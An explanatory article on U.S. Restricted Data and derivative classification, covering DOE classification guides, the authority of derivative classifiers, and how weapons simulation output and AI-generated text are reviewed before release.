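# Derivative classification of weapons simulation output and of text generated by AI models

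## What is Restricted Data, and what does it mean to classify something derivatively?

Restricted Data (RD) is the category in United States law for information about nuclear weapons and the special materials that go into them. Congress created the category in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it when rewriting the Act in 1954. The 1946 Act gave a civilian Atomic Energy Commission control of the subject, and the Department of Energy (DOE) later inherited the Commission's role. According to DOE's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the Act gives the department authority over RD across the government. A Navy office or a private contractor with RD in its files therefore follows DOE's rules on what is RD and who may declassify it.

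The definition of Restricted Data, which the Code of Federal Regulations takes from the Act, covers all data about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing what the Act calls special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and using that material to generate energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category under the Act. DOE's detailed rules are in Title 10, Part 1045, of the Code and were in force in August 2026. DOE's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) would have given Part 1045 a renewable expiry date five years out, but the department withdrew that rule in July after adverse comments. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) notes that a companion proposal with the same aim remained open.

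### Classified by statute

Most classified information in the United States is classified because an official decided that its release would damage national security. Officials with the power to make that decision have original classification authority, and the information they classify is called National Security Information (NSI). Information is not NSI until one of them classifies it, however damaging its release might be. Their authority comes from the president, currently through the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the system for the executive branch, still named the order as the source of the rules in August 2026, in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

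RD, by contrast, is classified without any official having to decide that it should be. *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Sinkula, 2018) describes it as information classified at its inception by the Atomic Energy Act itself. If a physicist at Los Alamos works out something new about the design of a weapon, it falls within the definition of RD even before any official has seen it. Such information is often called "born secret".

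The nickname overstates current practice a little. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, new information that fits the definition is *presumed* to be RD until one official, the Director of DOE's Office of Classification, has decided whether it is. The physicist's finding gets protection from the first minute, and at Los Alamos, Sinkula explains, staff handle new defense-related nuclear information as Secret Restricted Data while the Director considers it. But the Director may conclude that it needs no classification at all. The statute settles how people must treat the information in the meantime. (Information that private persons produce without a government contract takes a separate route, through the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy.)

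NSI and RD also differ in how they are declassified. A document that contains only NSI carries a date or event on which it is automatically declassified, unless someone has exempted it. RD has no such date or event. The Department of Energy's *RD/FRD Indicators* (2026), a booklet for reviewers in other agencies, explains that documents containing RD always need a review before declassification and that only DOE's reviewers can do it. Weapons data from 1955 is therefore still RD unless DOE has decided otherwise.

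Classified information has a level as well as a category. The level reflects the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. Top Secret means exceptionally grave damage to national security, and Secret means serious damage. Confidential means damage when applied to NSI, but for RD it means "undue risk to the common defense and security", a phrase from the Act. The marking on a page combines level and category, as in "Secret Restricted Data".

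Besides RD and NSI, two other categories cover nuclear information that has been removed from RD. Formerly Restricted Data is information about the military use of nuclear weapons. Despite its name, it is still classified, and DOE and the Department of Defense control it jointly. Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information concerns other countries' nuclear programs. DOE and the Director of National Intelligence remove it from RD so that intelligence agencies can handle it much as they handle NSI.

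### The initial determination and the derivative one

To "classify" can mean to decide whether *information* should be secret, or to decide whether a particular *document* contains or reveals information that someone has already decided should be secret. The rules keep these two tasks strictly separate. The Code of Federal Regulations defines "information" as facts, data or knowledge, as opposed to the medium that holds them, and "matter" as the medium, on paper or in electronic form.

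For RD, the decision about whether to classify information is called the initial determination, and only the Director of the Office of Classification can make it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the Director must first make sure that the information is not being classified to hide a violation of law, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition. The Director then consults two lists of presumptions, which are the starting point for any argument but can be overcome. The first list covers information presumed to be RD, including detailed designs of nuclear explosives and the properties of materials under the conditions reached in a nuclear explosion, where those properties are useful principally for weapons work. The second covers information presumed to be unclassified, including mathematics, basic physics and civilian power reactors (though not the technology for enriching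 uranium).

The Director then weighs seven considerations. Several concern whether publication would help an adversary develop countermeasures to American weapons, help another state or a terrorist group acquire a nuclear weapon, or hurt foreign relations. Two concern whether publication would benefit public discussion and economic growth, or the running of a government program. The last is whether knowledgeable observers already know the information or could readily see it, in which case classifying it would damage the credibility of the classification system. If significant doubt remains about the need to classify, the Director may not classify the information. This is a policy judgment about consequences, and sensible people could disagree about it.

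The Office of Classification publishes such determinations in classification guides. A guide is an approved document that lists specific pieces of information and shows whether each is classified and, if so, its level and category. Each entry is called a guide topic.

A derivative classifier (DC) is a person with training and expertise in a subject who reads a document and decides whether it reveals information that is already classified. According to Sinkula, the DC determines whether the document contains information that is "in substance" the same as what an approved guide describes as classified. Someone else has already decided that the information should be secret, so a DC who thinks the guide is too strict must still apply it, but may challenge it through a separate procedure.

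Suppose a guide topic classifies the number of a certain part that a plant produces in a year as Secret Restricted Data. An engineer writes a memo about staffing at the plant and mentions the number in passing. The DC marks the memo Secret Restricted Data. The marking would be the same if the memo left out the number but included a chart from which a reader could work it out. Now suppose the memo instead describes a new way of inspecting the part, and no guide mentions inspection methods. Even a DC who rightly suspects that the method is sensitive cannot declare it RD. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, that question goes to the Director, who alone can decide it.

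The same regulations limit DCs to subject areas where they have expertise and require them to base each decision on a guide, on a bulletin that supplements the guides, or on an existing classified document with markings on its individual portions. Except for the Defense Department's military and civilian staff, each DC must be appointed in writing, by name or by position. Contractor employees can be DCs, which matters because contractors run most of the weapons laboratories. At Los Alamos, Sinkula writes, DCs are almost always senior full-time employees with a background in physical science or engineering. The Department of Energy's *Identifying Classified Information* (2014), an order for the department's sites and contractors, also requires a Classification Officer for every field element that generates classified information or oversees contractors who do. The Classification Officer runs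 the local program and, at Los Alamos, trains and appoints the DCs.

This arrangement lets one small office set policy for everyone who handles nuclear weapons information, because the Director makes the hard judgment about the information once and many people can then apply it to many documents. It depends on the guides covering in advance, at least roughly, what the documents will contain.

### What counts as a document

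Sinkula's handbook defines a document broadly as any record of information, regardless of its physical form. Its examples include handwriting, paintings, engravings, sound recordings, film, and the "input, memory, program or output" of automatic data processing. The list has dated items such as punch cards and memory drums, but it also covers visual displays and anything else in digital or electronic format. The Code of Federal Regulations uses the term "matter" to similar effect, and includes electronic data both at rest and in transit, so an email counts even while it is being sent.

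Under the rules, a program's input file, the program itself, the contents of the computer's memory and the numbers on the screen can each be a document, and each can be classified separately. The definition of a document does not depend on whether a person composed the record.

The Code of Federal Regulations also requires a DC to review matter that potentially contains RD and is not meant for the public. If the matter is meant for the public, the Director of the Office of Classification or a DOE official with delegated authority must review it. Because the requirement covers matter that only potentially contains RD, review is required before anyone knows whether the matter is classified.

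### Simulations and language models

Two kinds of computer output concern us here, and they differ in ways that matter for a reviewer.

A weapons simulation is a program that calculates how a weapon, or part of one, would behave. The United States has conducted no nuclear explosive test since 1992, and its laboratories rely heavily on these calculations to judge whether the weapons in the stockpile still work. The user supplies the object's shapes, dimensions and materials, along with the starting conditions and tables of how the materials respond to pressure and heat. The program divides the object into many small cells. It uses the equations of physics to calculate quantities such as density and temperature in each cell a tiny fraction of a second later, then repeats the calculation from those results.

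A simulation's output is mostly numbers. A three-dimensional grid with a thousand cells along each side has a billion cells, and if the program saves ten quantities for every cell at a thousand moments, the run produces ten trillion numbers. (These are round figures for illustration and don't describe an actual calculation.) The output also includes plots, films, logs of the run, and the few summary figures that an analyst copies into a report. Nobody writes the ten trillion numbers individually, but somebody chooses the inputs, and the form of the output is fixed before the run, so a column of temperatures holds temperatures whatever the result.

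A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of writing by having it repeatedly predict the next word or piece of a word. After each prediction, the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to make the correct continuation more probable. The trained model consists of these weights. They do not hold the original documents as separate files, although models can sometimes reproduce stretches of their training text word for word.

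Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training. Developers might use a laboratory's own reports, examples of good answers, or people's ratings of the model's replies. Fine-tuning changes the weights again, so it can add new information to the model as well as change how it answers.

A person types a prompt, and the model generates a continuation piece by piece. It normally picks each piece partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. The prompt does not change the model's weights. Many systems also use retrieval, in which a search program first selects passages that seem relevant from a collection of files and adds them to the prompt, so the model can use them when generating a reply.

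How a fact got into the reply matters to a reviewer. If it came from a retrieved report with classification markings, the reviewer can compare the two. The Code of Federal Regulations already calls such a report a "source document", meaning existing marked matter whose information someone has paraphrased, restated or put into new form. If the fact came from the model's weights, there may be no single report to compare it with. The reply may also contain a statement that appeared in no document, because the model combined information or made an error.

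The everyday rules assume that this process starts with a person. According to Sinkula, a Los Alamos employee who originates a document in a potentially classified subject area must take it to a DC. The employee knows the document's purpose and sources, and can answer the DC's questions about both. A language model's user originates only the question. The ten pages the model returns have no author in that sense, and the user can get ten different pages a minute later by asking again.

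ISOO (2026) issued Notice 2026-01 on how agencies should handle classified national security information and controlled unclassified information with AI systems. RD, however, remains under DOE's authority and the Atomic Energy Act, and anything that may contain it must be reviewed. Can a rule made for documents written by people be applied to text that a machine produces on demand? If so, who would review that text, and who would be responsible for the decision?

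## How does a derivative classifier reach a decision from a guide?

DCs review a document using a classification guide and their own knowledge of the subject. They have to recognize what the guide describes in documents usually written by people who never saw it. Sinkula explains that at Los Alamos only DCs may possess and use the guides, because applying them often takes difficult judgments. Other staff can get extracts that give the reasons for classification and the broad guidance.

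### The guides

The Department of Energy (2022) counted 128 classification guides when it reviewed its guidance that year. Eighty-eight of them contained a total of 3,374 topics on National Security Information, a count that excludes topics on RD.

The guides on nuclear weapons come in tiers. The Department of Energy's *Joint DOE/DoD Topical Classification Guide for Nuclear Assembly Systems* (1997), which the department has released with deletions, shows how the tiers fit together. Reviewers removed even the chapter titles but left much of the introduction. According to the introduction, weapons work has produced too much information, of too many kinds, for a single document to cover in detail.

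CG-W-5, a policy guide that DOE shares with the Department of Defense, gives only the broad outline of what is classified about nuclear weapons. Topical guides such as the 1997 one sit below it, and each covers one aspect of weapons in more detail. Local guides are the most specific, covering individual components or systems, or the work of a particular site or program. A derivative classifier with a report about one plant should look for a local guide as well as the topical one.

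DOE headquarters keeps the tiers consistent. A site's Classification Officer may draft a local guide, but has to base it on existing guidance and send it to the Director of the Office of Classification for approval. An archived web page on DOE's *Office of Technical Guidance* describes the headquarters staff who manage these approvals and develop the department-wide guides. DOE's *Classification Guidance*, part of an older order, describes a general policy guide that headquarters staff used when preparing and approving other guides. Nobody else was to classify from it. That restriction makes sense because policy written for a whole field is hard to apply to one paragraph of a report.

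Each of the nine chapters in the Department of Energy's 1997 guide has the same four parts: a general discussion, the reasons for classification, broad guidance, and the topics. Each topic pairs a statement with its classification. Two invented examples are "Fact that Plant A makes part B: U" and "Number of part B in a shipment: CRD", where U stands for unclassified and CRD for Confidential Restricted Data.

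Other controls may still keep "U" information from the public. For example, some topics label information Official Use Only, which means it is unclassified but could damage government, commercial or private interests if it reached people who don't need it for their work.

The classification can also depend on whether a document identifies a particular weapon. The 1997 guide calls a weapon "specified" if the document identifies it by its designator, part number or delivery vehicle. The same kind of information often has one classification level for a specified weapon and another for weapons in general.

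According to Sinkula, the bulletins that supplement the guides each address a specific issue and may interpret, clarify or expand a guide. Bulletin GEN-16, for instance, covers what cleared staff should do when classified information appears in a newspaper or on a website. They are not allowed to tell uncleared people whether the information is accurate or classified.

Guides go out of date, and the Department of Energy's 2014 order sets a timetable for maintaining them. Someone must review each guide from cover to cover at least once every five years and submit any updates within 90 days of finishing. When headquarters issues new guidance, Classification Officers have 60 days to distribute it to their DCs, who then have 45 days to insert the changed pages or correct the text by hand. A correction can therefore take more than three months to get from a site's Classification Officer into a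 DC's copy. (If the change raises the classification of some information, the Classification Officer must distribute it as soon as possible.)

The record of page changes at the front of the 1997 guide lists eight changes between June 1999 and February 2019, with none from April 2003 until August 2015. A DC may therefore be applying wording that is decades old. The gap does not prove that the guide was neglected, because a review that found nothing to amend would leave no entry.

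### Drawing the line in words

Most topics are classified or otherwise unavailable to the public, but a published list that pairs unclassified and classified statements about weapons research gives a fair idea of how they work. The table gives five of the pairs in shortened form. A "code" here means a computer program.

| Subject | Unclassified | Classified |
|---|---|---|
| Physics of fluids and radiation | Basic theory, when not applied to the design of nuclear explosives | Work that reveals a weapon design interest or is important to weapon design |
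| Computing methods | Techniques not associated with weapon design | Any description, apart from the name, of a code developed or used for weapon design |
| Identity of codes | Names of codes used for weapon design | The fact that an unclassified code is used or useful for weapon design |
| Codes and their results | Codes developed for unclassified programs, with results that reveal nothing classified | Codes or results that reveal classified design information or classified properties of materials |
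| Manufacturing | Techniques and equipment in general | Techniques and equipment of unique significance for making nuclear explosives |

In most of these pairs, whether work is classified depends on its purpose or what it reveals. The basic theory of how fluids move is public, but a page of it may be classified in a report that shows why a weapon designer needed that theory.

In the pair on the identity of codes, the name of a code that the laboratories use to design weapons is unclassified, but the fact that a particular publicly available program is useful for the same purpose is classified. The likely reason is that a name alone doesn't help a foreign designer, while the other fact would point the designer to a tool that anyone can obtain.

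Terms such as "reveal", "important" and "unique significance" leave a good deal to the DC. The list defines design information as any item that is necessary for building a device or that contributes to an understanding of how it functions. "Contributes to" could cover a great many graphs, and two experienced people might well disagree about a particular one. (DCs today have to go by the current guides, which may draw some of these lines elsewhere.)

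### Who may decide

Because the guides leave so much to judgment, DOE restricts who may apply them. At Los Alamos, according to Sinkula, a line manager must nominate each candidate in writing. The candidate needs a Q clearance (the broader of two clearances the handbook describes), demonstrated competence in the subject area, and knowledge of the relevant classification procedures and guides. The candidate then takes a training program and a test on the basic principles of classification. The Classification Office grants authority in writing to those who pass.

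The Department of Energy's order, which applies across the department's sites, is less demanding in some respects. Classification Officers must have a relevant scientific or technical degree or work experience, but DCs need only be competent in the subject and familiar with classification policy. All new DCs take an examination on subjects that include using guides, marking documents and the penalties for misusing their authority. Practical exercises with real or simulated documents are optional for DCs but compulsory for derivative declassifiers (DDs), who may lower or remove a classification.

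The letter of appointment lists the subject areas the DC may review, such as nuclear weapon design or gas centrifuges, and the DC's jurisdiction, meaning the office or site whose documents the DC may handle. It can also add special limits, for example on the age of the documents.

DCs must retrain every two years. If they miss the deadline, their authority lapses until they retrain. If they still haven't retrained after another 90 days, the official who appointed them must withdraw it. Los Alamos adds a refresher course every year and a test every two years, whereas the order leaves testing during retraining to the appointing official. A supervisor must also ask for the authority to end if the DC no longer needs it or doesn't exercise it reliably.

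A derivative classifier (DC) may not delegate the authority to classify, and a colleague who stands in for an absent DC does not acquire it. Classification Officers may assign many of their functions to qualified staff in writing, but they cannot delegate their own authority to classify either. Sinkula tells DCs to consult other DCs or the Classification Office when they are unsure, but the DC who asked for advice still makes the decision.

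A DC can decide that a new document is unclassified, or that a document already marked as classified needs a higher marking. Only a DD can lower a marking, even one that the DC applied. Declassifying a document normally takes two reviewers, at least one of whom must be a DD. At Los Alamos, the only DDs are analysts in the Classification Office.

Under the order, a DC also may not clear a document in a classified subject area for public release unless the Classification Officer has delegated that task in writing. DCs and Classification Officers generally may not delegate their authority, and this exception applies only between people who are already DCs.

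### From document to marking

An invented case illustrates the procedure in Sinkula's handbook. An engineer at a weapons plant writes a report about shipping a batch of parts to a Navy base. The report gives the number of parts and the shipping date, and the engineer takes it to a derivative classifier.

The DC first checks that the subject falls within both their expertise and their written authority. A DC appointed for gas centrifuges would have to pass the report to someone else, however simple it looked. Sinkula also advises DCs to turn down a document if they feel they lack the technical knowledge, even when their appointment covers the subject.

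Next, the DC looks for information that another agency or a foreign government might have classified. The shipment date may fall under the Defense Department's authority, so the DC must check whether a joint guide or one of that department's own guides covers it. The Classification Office can help if the DC doesn't have an approved guide.

The DC then compares the rest of the report with DOE's guides, looking for topics that describe, in substance, what the report reveals. This is more than a search for matching words. The handbook gives DCs three questions to consider:

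- How is the information or item used? A lathe is an ordinary machine, but a report that connects it with a particular weapon part may say something about how the part is made.
- What could a reader infer from the information and its context? If the engineer had left out the number of parts but given the weight of the batch and the weight of one part, any reader could do the division.
- Does the information form a classified association with other information that is unclassified? Here the DC has to think about facts elsewhere in the report and outside it.

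Suppose a DOE topic classifies the number of parts as Confidential Restricted Data, while the Defense Department's guide classifies the date as Secret National Security Information. The report as a whole takes the highest level and the highest category of anything in it, even if they come from different facts, so it is Secret Restricted Data although no single fact in it has that classification. Sinkula gives the same combination as an example.

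The DC must also classify the title and any abstract. Titles should be unclassified except in extraordinary circumstances, because people copy them into mail logs, receipts and databases.

Finally, the DC marks the report or gives the details to someone trained in marking. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the front page must have the classification level at the top and bottom, a notice that the document contains Restricted Data, and a classification authority block, which identifies who classified the document and on what basis. The sample block in the regulations has "Classified By: Jane Doe, Nuclear Analyst, DOE" and, below it, the short title and date of a guide. Because the engineer's report draws on two guides, the DC would attach a list of both.

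The block names a person and a guide that later readers can consult, but it doesn't necessarily show which sentence made the report secret. Documents containing RD need a portion marking only on the title, not on each paragraph. This makes it harder to classify new documents from old ones, because a DC can rely on an old document only if its portions are marked. For RD at DOE sites, the department's order also requires a Classification Officer to have authorized the practice. The guide therefore remains the normal basis for a decision.

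If nothing in the report had matched a classified topic, the DC would have considered two controls on unclassified information, Official Use Only and Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information. Congress created the second category in 1981 for some sensitive facts about producing, using and safeguarding nuclear material. Only DCs with an additional appointment can decide whether a document contains such information.

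When neither control applies, the DC tells the author that the document is unclassified and does not need to mark it. Sinkula encourages but does not require DCs to keep records of the documents they have reviewed. A decision not to classify may therefore leave no written record, unlike a decision to classify, which puts a name on the front page. If an unmarked document later turns out to contain RD, nobody may be able to tell from the document whether a DC made a mistake or never saw it.

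### When the guide has no clear answer

The invented report was easy to review because a guide topic covered each fact in it. Sinkula warns derivative classifiers that they cannot treat information as unclassified merely because no guide classifies it. Guides cover what their writers knew about or expected, and new work may well go beyond that.

A DC can sometimes call information unclassified even when no topic in the guide settles the question. The text may have no technical or programmatic content, as in a parking notice, or it may be identical to information that DOE, the Department of Defense or another agency has officially released as unclassified. A leak to a newspaper does not count as official release, and congressional records and hearings do not necessarily count either.

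When no current guidance exists, the Department of Energy's order allows the use of unclassified topics from canceled guides to show that information is not classified. DCs at Los Alamos may not keep superseded guides, however, even for reference. Only the Classification Officer may keep them, so in practice a DC has to ask that officer.

If the available guides don't settle the question, the derivative classifier refers it upward. At Los Alamos it goes to the site's Classification Officer, who may know of another guide that applies, and then to the federal Classification Officer at the local field office. If nobody can find any guidance, the Code of Federal Regulations requires it to go to the Director of the Office of Classification. The Director has 30 days to decide whether existing guidance already covers the information. If it doesn't, the Director must make an initial determination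 and report the result within 90 days of receiving the matter. Until then, everyone must protect the document as at least Secret Restricted Data.

Such determinations go into the guides where appropriate, so one DC's question can become a topic that other DCs look up. The physicist who wrote the document may have waited three months for the determination.

Guides can also contradict each other. Sinkula traces such conflicts to ambiguous wording, an outdated guide, or topics that really do disagree. If a guide is outdated, the DC should use the most recent one. If two topics describe the information equally well but give it different levels, the DC must apply the more restrictive level until the Classification Office clarifies the matter.

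Guides for some fast-moving subjects include topics for new developments. Under these topics, DCs must protect anything beyond the scope of the existing topics at the highest level and category and refer it to headquarters. So a laboratory that discovered an unexpected effect could not just classify the finding under the nearest existing topic.

The deadlines of 30 and 90 days come from the current version of Part 1045, which DOE issued in December 2018, ten months after the Los Alamos handbook. The order on identifying classified information dates from October 2014, when it replaced a version from 2011, and it still uses the term "Restricted Data Classifier" for the person whom the regulations now call an "RD Derivative Classifier". The three documents agree on the DC's main duties, and all require competence in the subject, retraining every two years and referral when the guidance does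 not cover a case. The handbook is useful for seeing how a laboratory carries out these duties, but the regulations are the better authority on deadlines and on what can serve as a source.

### Honest mistakes and punishable ones

The rules for unclear cases all lean toward secrecy, but overclassification is also an error. Sinkula gives the example of a DC who declares a Confidential document Secret Restricted Data, which is misclassification just as marking it too low would be. The handbook explains that agencies differ in their clearance requirements, so a marking that is too high can keep information from people in another agency who need it. The rule to apply the more restrictive topic when topics conflict is meant to be temporary, until someone finds the right answer.

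Under the Department of Energy's order, classification officials, including DCs, "must not face penalties" for misclassifying a document if they acted within their authority and interpreted the guidance reasonably. At Los Alamos, according to Sinkula, the Classification Office may overrule a DC who has misread a broadly worded topic, but does not issue a security infraction if the DC followed the proper procedures. This protection seems sensible because DCs have to interpret the guidance, and if an honest misreading could end their careers, their safest course would be to mark everything Secret.

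Knowing, willful or negligent misclassification can cost DCs their authority and lead to disciplinary action, and the handbook also warns of criminal and civil penalties. The order's examples of such conduct include classifying without authority, exceeding the authority granted, and failing to obtain a required review, but not legitimate disagreement about what the guidance means.

Whether a DC can be punished for a wrong marking depends largely on the procedure the DC followed. Suppose two DCs mark a report at the same wrong level. One had authority for the subject, checked the current guide and chose a defensible reading of an ambiguous topic. The other had no authority for the subject and guessed. Only the DC who guessed has committed a punishable act.

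Other people can correct a decision without accusing the DC of anything. Every year, Classification Officers check a statistical sample of their organization's classified documents and a comparable number of unclassified documents on classified subjects. Under the order, employees are also "encouraged and expected" to challenge classifications they believe are wrong, and retribution against them is forbidden. At Los Alamos, they can first talk to the DC and then go to the Classification Office. They can also write at any time directly to the Director, who must reply within 60 days. If still dissatisfied, they can appeal to an Associate Under Secretary of Energy. Challenges about RD end there, but those about National Security Information can go on to an interagency panel.

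The company or university that runs a site must do more than appoint DCs. Under the order's requirements for contractors, it must also provide enough staff for the classification program and make sure that only people with the right authority classify documents. If it violates the provisions on safeguarding Restricted Data, the government can impose a civil penalty under the Atomic Energy Act.

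## How is the output of a classified simulation reviewed?

A weapons simulation stores its results on a computer approved for classified work. At that point nobody has decided whether any of them are classified, and most will never leave the machine. When an analyst prints a page or copies a file off the computer, someone has to decide how to mark it. Until then, the laboratory protects the output as if it were as sensitive as anything else on the computer.

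### System high and working papers

Sinkula explains that, as a precaution, many classified systems at Los Alamos automatically mark every printout with the highest level and category of information on the system, usually as a Secret Restricted Data working paper. This is called treating output as "system high". The marking doesn't depend on what the printout contains, so a lunch menu would get the same marking as a drawing of a weapon part.

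The marking is crude because the computer cannot distinguish information by its content, such as a menu from a drawing, so everything on it gets the protection for which the system is approved. *Trusted Download*, a set of Defense Security Service (DSS) rules from the 2000s, makes this point about the computers of the defense contractors that DSS supervised.

Sandia National Laboratories, another weapons laboratory, leaves more to the individual in its short staff guide, *Getting Started with Classified*. Employees mark output at the highest level and category they believe it contains, and use system high only if they are unsure. Sandia also defines system high by what the system is approved to hold, whereas Los Alamos defines it by what is actually on the system. If a computer approved for Secret Restricted Data held only Confidential files, an unsure employee at Sandia would still mark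 a printout Secret.

A working paper is a draft with temporary markings. Under Sinkula's rules, its first page must show "Working Paper" or "Draft", its creation date, and the highest classification the contents might have. It also needs a classified cover sheet, and staff must destroy it when they no longer need it. If they keep it for more than 180 days or file it permanently, they must mark and control it like a finished document, so a DC has to review it. Sinkula applies the 180-day limit to electronic documents too.

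Some files never stop changing. The Department of Energy's *Administrative Change to DOE O 471.6 Admin Chg 2, Information Security* (2015) allows sites to treat a frequently updated "living" document, such as one belonging to an ongoing experiment or study, as if it originated on each date that someone changes it. A results file that an analyst updates every month could therefore remain a working paper for years, although the site's security plan must explain how staff will show that the file really is "living". (The department updated this order again in August 2023, according to Piechowski (2023), in *DOE O 471.6 Chg 4 (LtdChg), Information Security*, so the current wording may differ.)

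### When a printout needs a review

The Department of Energy's *DOE O 475.2B* (2014), the same order that governs the training of DCs, has a paragraph on printed output from classified computers. A DC must review the printout to determine its classification unless one of three exemptions applies:

- It is a final document that has already had its review and has the appropriate markings.
- It is a working paper, marked either at the highest level and category its contents might have or at the highest level and category on the system.
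- Someone has verified that the program produces consistent output, and the Classification Officer has determined that this output is always unclassified or always classified at a particular level and category.

The exemption for working papers mostly postpones the review. An analyst can print drafts, mark each one Secret Restricted Data and shred them without a DC's review. A draft needs that review when it is about to become a finished document, when someone wants to handle it at a lower level, or when the 180 days run out.

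The exemption for consistent output can remove the need for individual reviews. For example, a program might end every run by printing a page with the date, the number of processors used and the time taken. The Classification Officer could examine those three fields once, find that they reveal nothing classified whatever their values, and document the decision. Every later printout with the same fields could rely on that decision. If a programmer added a field for the name of the part being modeled, the page would need a new review.

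Los Alamos appears to be stricter. Sinkula's handbook requires a DC to review *all* printed output from classified systems, however the system has marked it. This includes printouts from nuclear material inventory software, which seems an obvious candidate for the exemption because it prints much the same fields every time. The handbook refers readers to the order for the complete requirements, so its statement may just be a summary. But the specific mention of inventory software suggests that the laboratory did not want DCs to assume that a machine's marking was good enough.

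Under the department's 2015 information security order, hard-copy output includes microfiche, film and other media as well as paper. Staff must mark it either according to a review or as a working paper. The person who originated the output is responsible for getting a derivative classifier to review any final product that may contain classified information.

The computer that produced the output determines how people must protect it before the review. The DC's decision depends on what the output reveals, so the DC compares its contents with the guides, as for any other document. A lunch menu from a classified computer is therefore unclassified. If a DC at Los Alamos finds classified information in an email on an unclassified system, the email is classified, and the recipient may have to report a security incident.

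### One review or two

A single derivative classifier (DC) can remove a system-high marking, but declassifying a finished document takes two people, the second of whom must be a derivative declassifier (DD). The requirements differ even when both pages are marked "Secret Restricted Data" and both end up unclassified.

A printer applies the system-high marking to simulation output automatically, before any derivative classifier (DC) has reviewed the page. If a DC then finds the page unclassified, that is the first determination anyone has made about it, so there is nothing to declassify. The classification authority block on a finished document, by contrast, names a DC who concluded that the document contained something classified. A later reader who sees nothing sensitive may be right, or may have missed what the earlier DC noticed, so it makes sense to ask for a second opinion before removing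 the marking.

The same distinction affects how analysts prepare unclassified versions of classified reports. According to Sinkula, an analyst who wants a version for colleagues without clearances can delete the classified passages while the report is still a draft and take the result to one DC, who reviews it as a new document. Its title must include the words "Unclassified Version". If the analyst waits until a DC has reviewed and marked the classified report, the same deletions count as redaction, and both a DC and a DD must review the result, even if the final text is the same.

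The review a plot needs also depends on where the analyst got it. If it comes straight from the simulation's output, one DC can decide that it is unclassified. If the analyst takes it from a finished Secret report for use as a separate unclassified document, both a DC and a DD must review it. Sinkula notes that this is true even if the analyst retypes the material instead of copying it. The order makes an exception for a complete section already marked as unclassified throughout, which needs no new review unless it is meant for the public. Analysts may not often be able to use this exception, because reports containing Restricted Data need not have markings on their individual portions.

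A reasonable objection to the single review is that no second reader can catch the DC's mistake. If a DC wrongly clears a system-high page, the information loses its protection just as it would after a mistaken declassification. At least one laboratory requires a second DC when the output is a file going to an unclassified network.

### Moving a file to an unclassified network

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which also does weapons work, uses a system called the File Interchange Service to move files between its classified and unclassified computers. According to the system's manual, a user moves a file into the classified network by putting it in a folder, and the file then crosses a one-way electronic link, typically within 10 to 15 minutes. No DC has to review the file, because it is moving to a place with more protection. Sandia also automates transfers in this direction for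 some software packages, which staff build on unclassified networks and send to classified ones (Warren, 2018).

Moving a file out of the classified network takes much longer. Most users at Livermore are not allowed to do it. Those who need to must specify the kinds of files they will move, get approval from the head of their division or department, and renew their accounts every year. The request form, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *File Interchange Service (FIS)* (2025), also assigns each user to a "pool" of derivative classifiers (DCs).

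Under a separate guide from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, every DC in a pool must be able to review the files of every user assigned to it, and users cannot choose a reviewer from another pool. The laboratory's *File Interchange Service (FIS) Derivative Classifier (DC) Pool Change* (2022), the form for changing a pool's membership, bars DCs from reviewing their own files.

The procedure has several steps:

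1. The user places the file in a folder on the classified side and contacts a DC from the pool. They usually begin by discussing what the file contains.
2. The DC moves the file to a review area that the user cannot reach, then copies it to another classified computer to read it. The version in the review area stays there, so the user cannot change it after the DC has approved it.
3. A second DC confirms the decision, either by receiving the file or by reading it on the first DC's screen.
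4. If both find the file unclassified, the DC marks it "pass", and staff send it to the unclassified network by tape. This takes another hour or two.
5. If the file fails, the system deletes it from the transfer server and overwrites the space.

The ordinary route accepts only text files. DCs must reject any binary file, meaning one whose data people cannot read directly, and images and films go through a special process. Livermore's guide does not give a reason, but the DSS rules suggest one. Files can contain things that aren't visible on the screen, such as tracked changes, notes, or objects hidden behind a picture. DSS considered only one method of taking unclassified information off a classified system to be "safe", which was to print it and have a knowledgeable person review the paper. Staff could then scan the pages into the other computer.

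For large printed products, the DSS rules required reviewers to check at least 20 percent of the output, or 2,000 pages of a 10,000-page printout. A reviewer who checked a random 20 percent of the pages would miss a single classified page four times out of five. Sampling therefore works best when all the pages are of the same kind, so that any one of them is a fair guide to the others. For electronic files, DSS's transfer procedure called for reading the whole file.

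### Release to the public

Livermore warns users on its request form that transferring a file to the laboratory's unclassified network does not replace the separate review needed before they distribute it outside the laboratory. Los Alamos makes a similar distinction for web pages. A page on an internal unclassified server needs only one DC review, but a page on a public server has to go through the laboratory's release process.

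Under the department's order, only the Classification Officer and delegated derivative classifiers may review material for public release, including testimony to Congress, websites and information for news organizations. At Los Alamos, the Classification Officer or an analyst in the Classification Office does this review. Sandia requires its formal review whenever the audience is public, widespread, uncontrolled or unknown.

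The author's own derivative classifier (DC) still has a role. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2021) asks anyone submitting a document to its electronic release system to name both a DC and the responsible line manager.

The order doesn't explain why the Classification Officer is also involved, but there are at least two good reasons. First, a DC knows one subject area and may never see what other groups at the laboratory are publishing. The Classification Office sees documents from all of them, so it is better placed to notice when two individually harmless papers reveal something together. Second, a mistake is hard to undo. Readers keep their copies, and other DCs may repeat the mistake by treating identical information as unclassified because the government has officially released it.

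### Four products of one run

A hypothetical example shows how these rules apply to a simulation's different outputs. An analyst simulates how a metal bracket inside a weapon vibrates while a truck carries the weapon along a rough road. A guide topic classifies the bracket's dimensions as Secret Restricted Data, but the bracket's existence and the general methods for calculating vibration are unclassified. The analyst's laboratory moves files the same way Livermore does.

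The analyst has different plans for each of the four products.

| Product | Where it is going | Review needed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data dump | Nowhere; it stays on the classified computer | None while it remains a properly marked working paper |
| Unlabeled plot | A colleague on the unclassified network | Two DCs, through the special process for images |
| Table with labels | A finished classified report | One DC |
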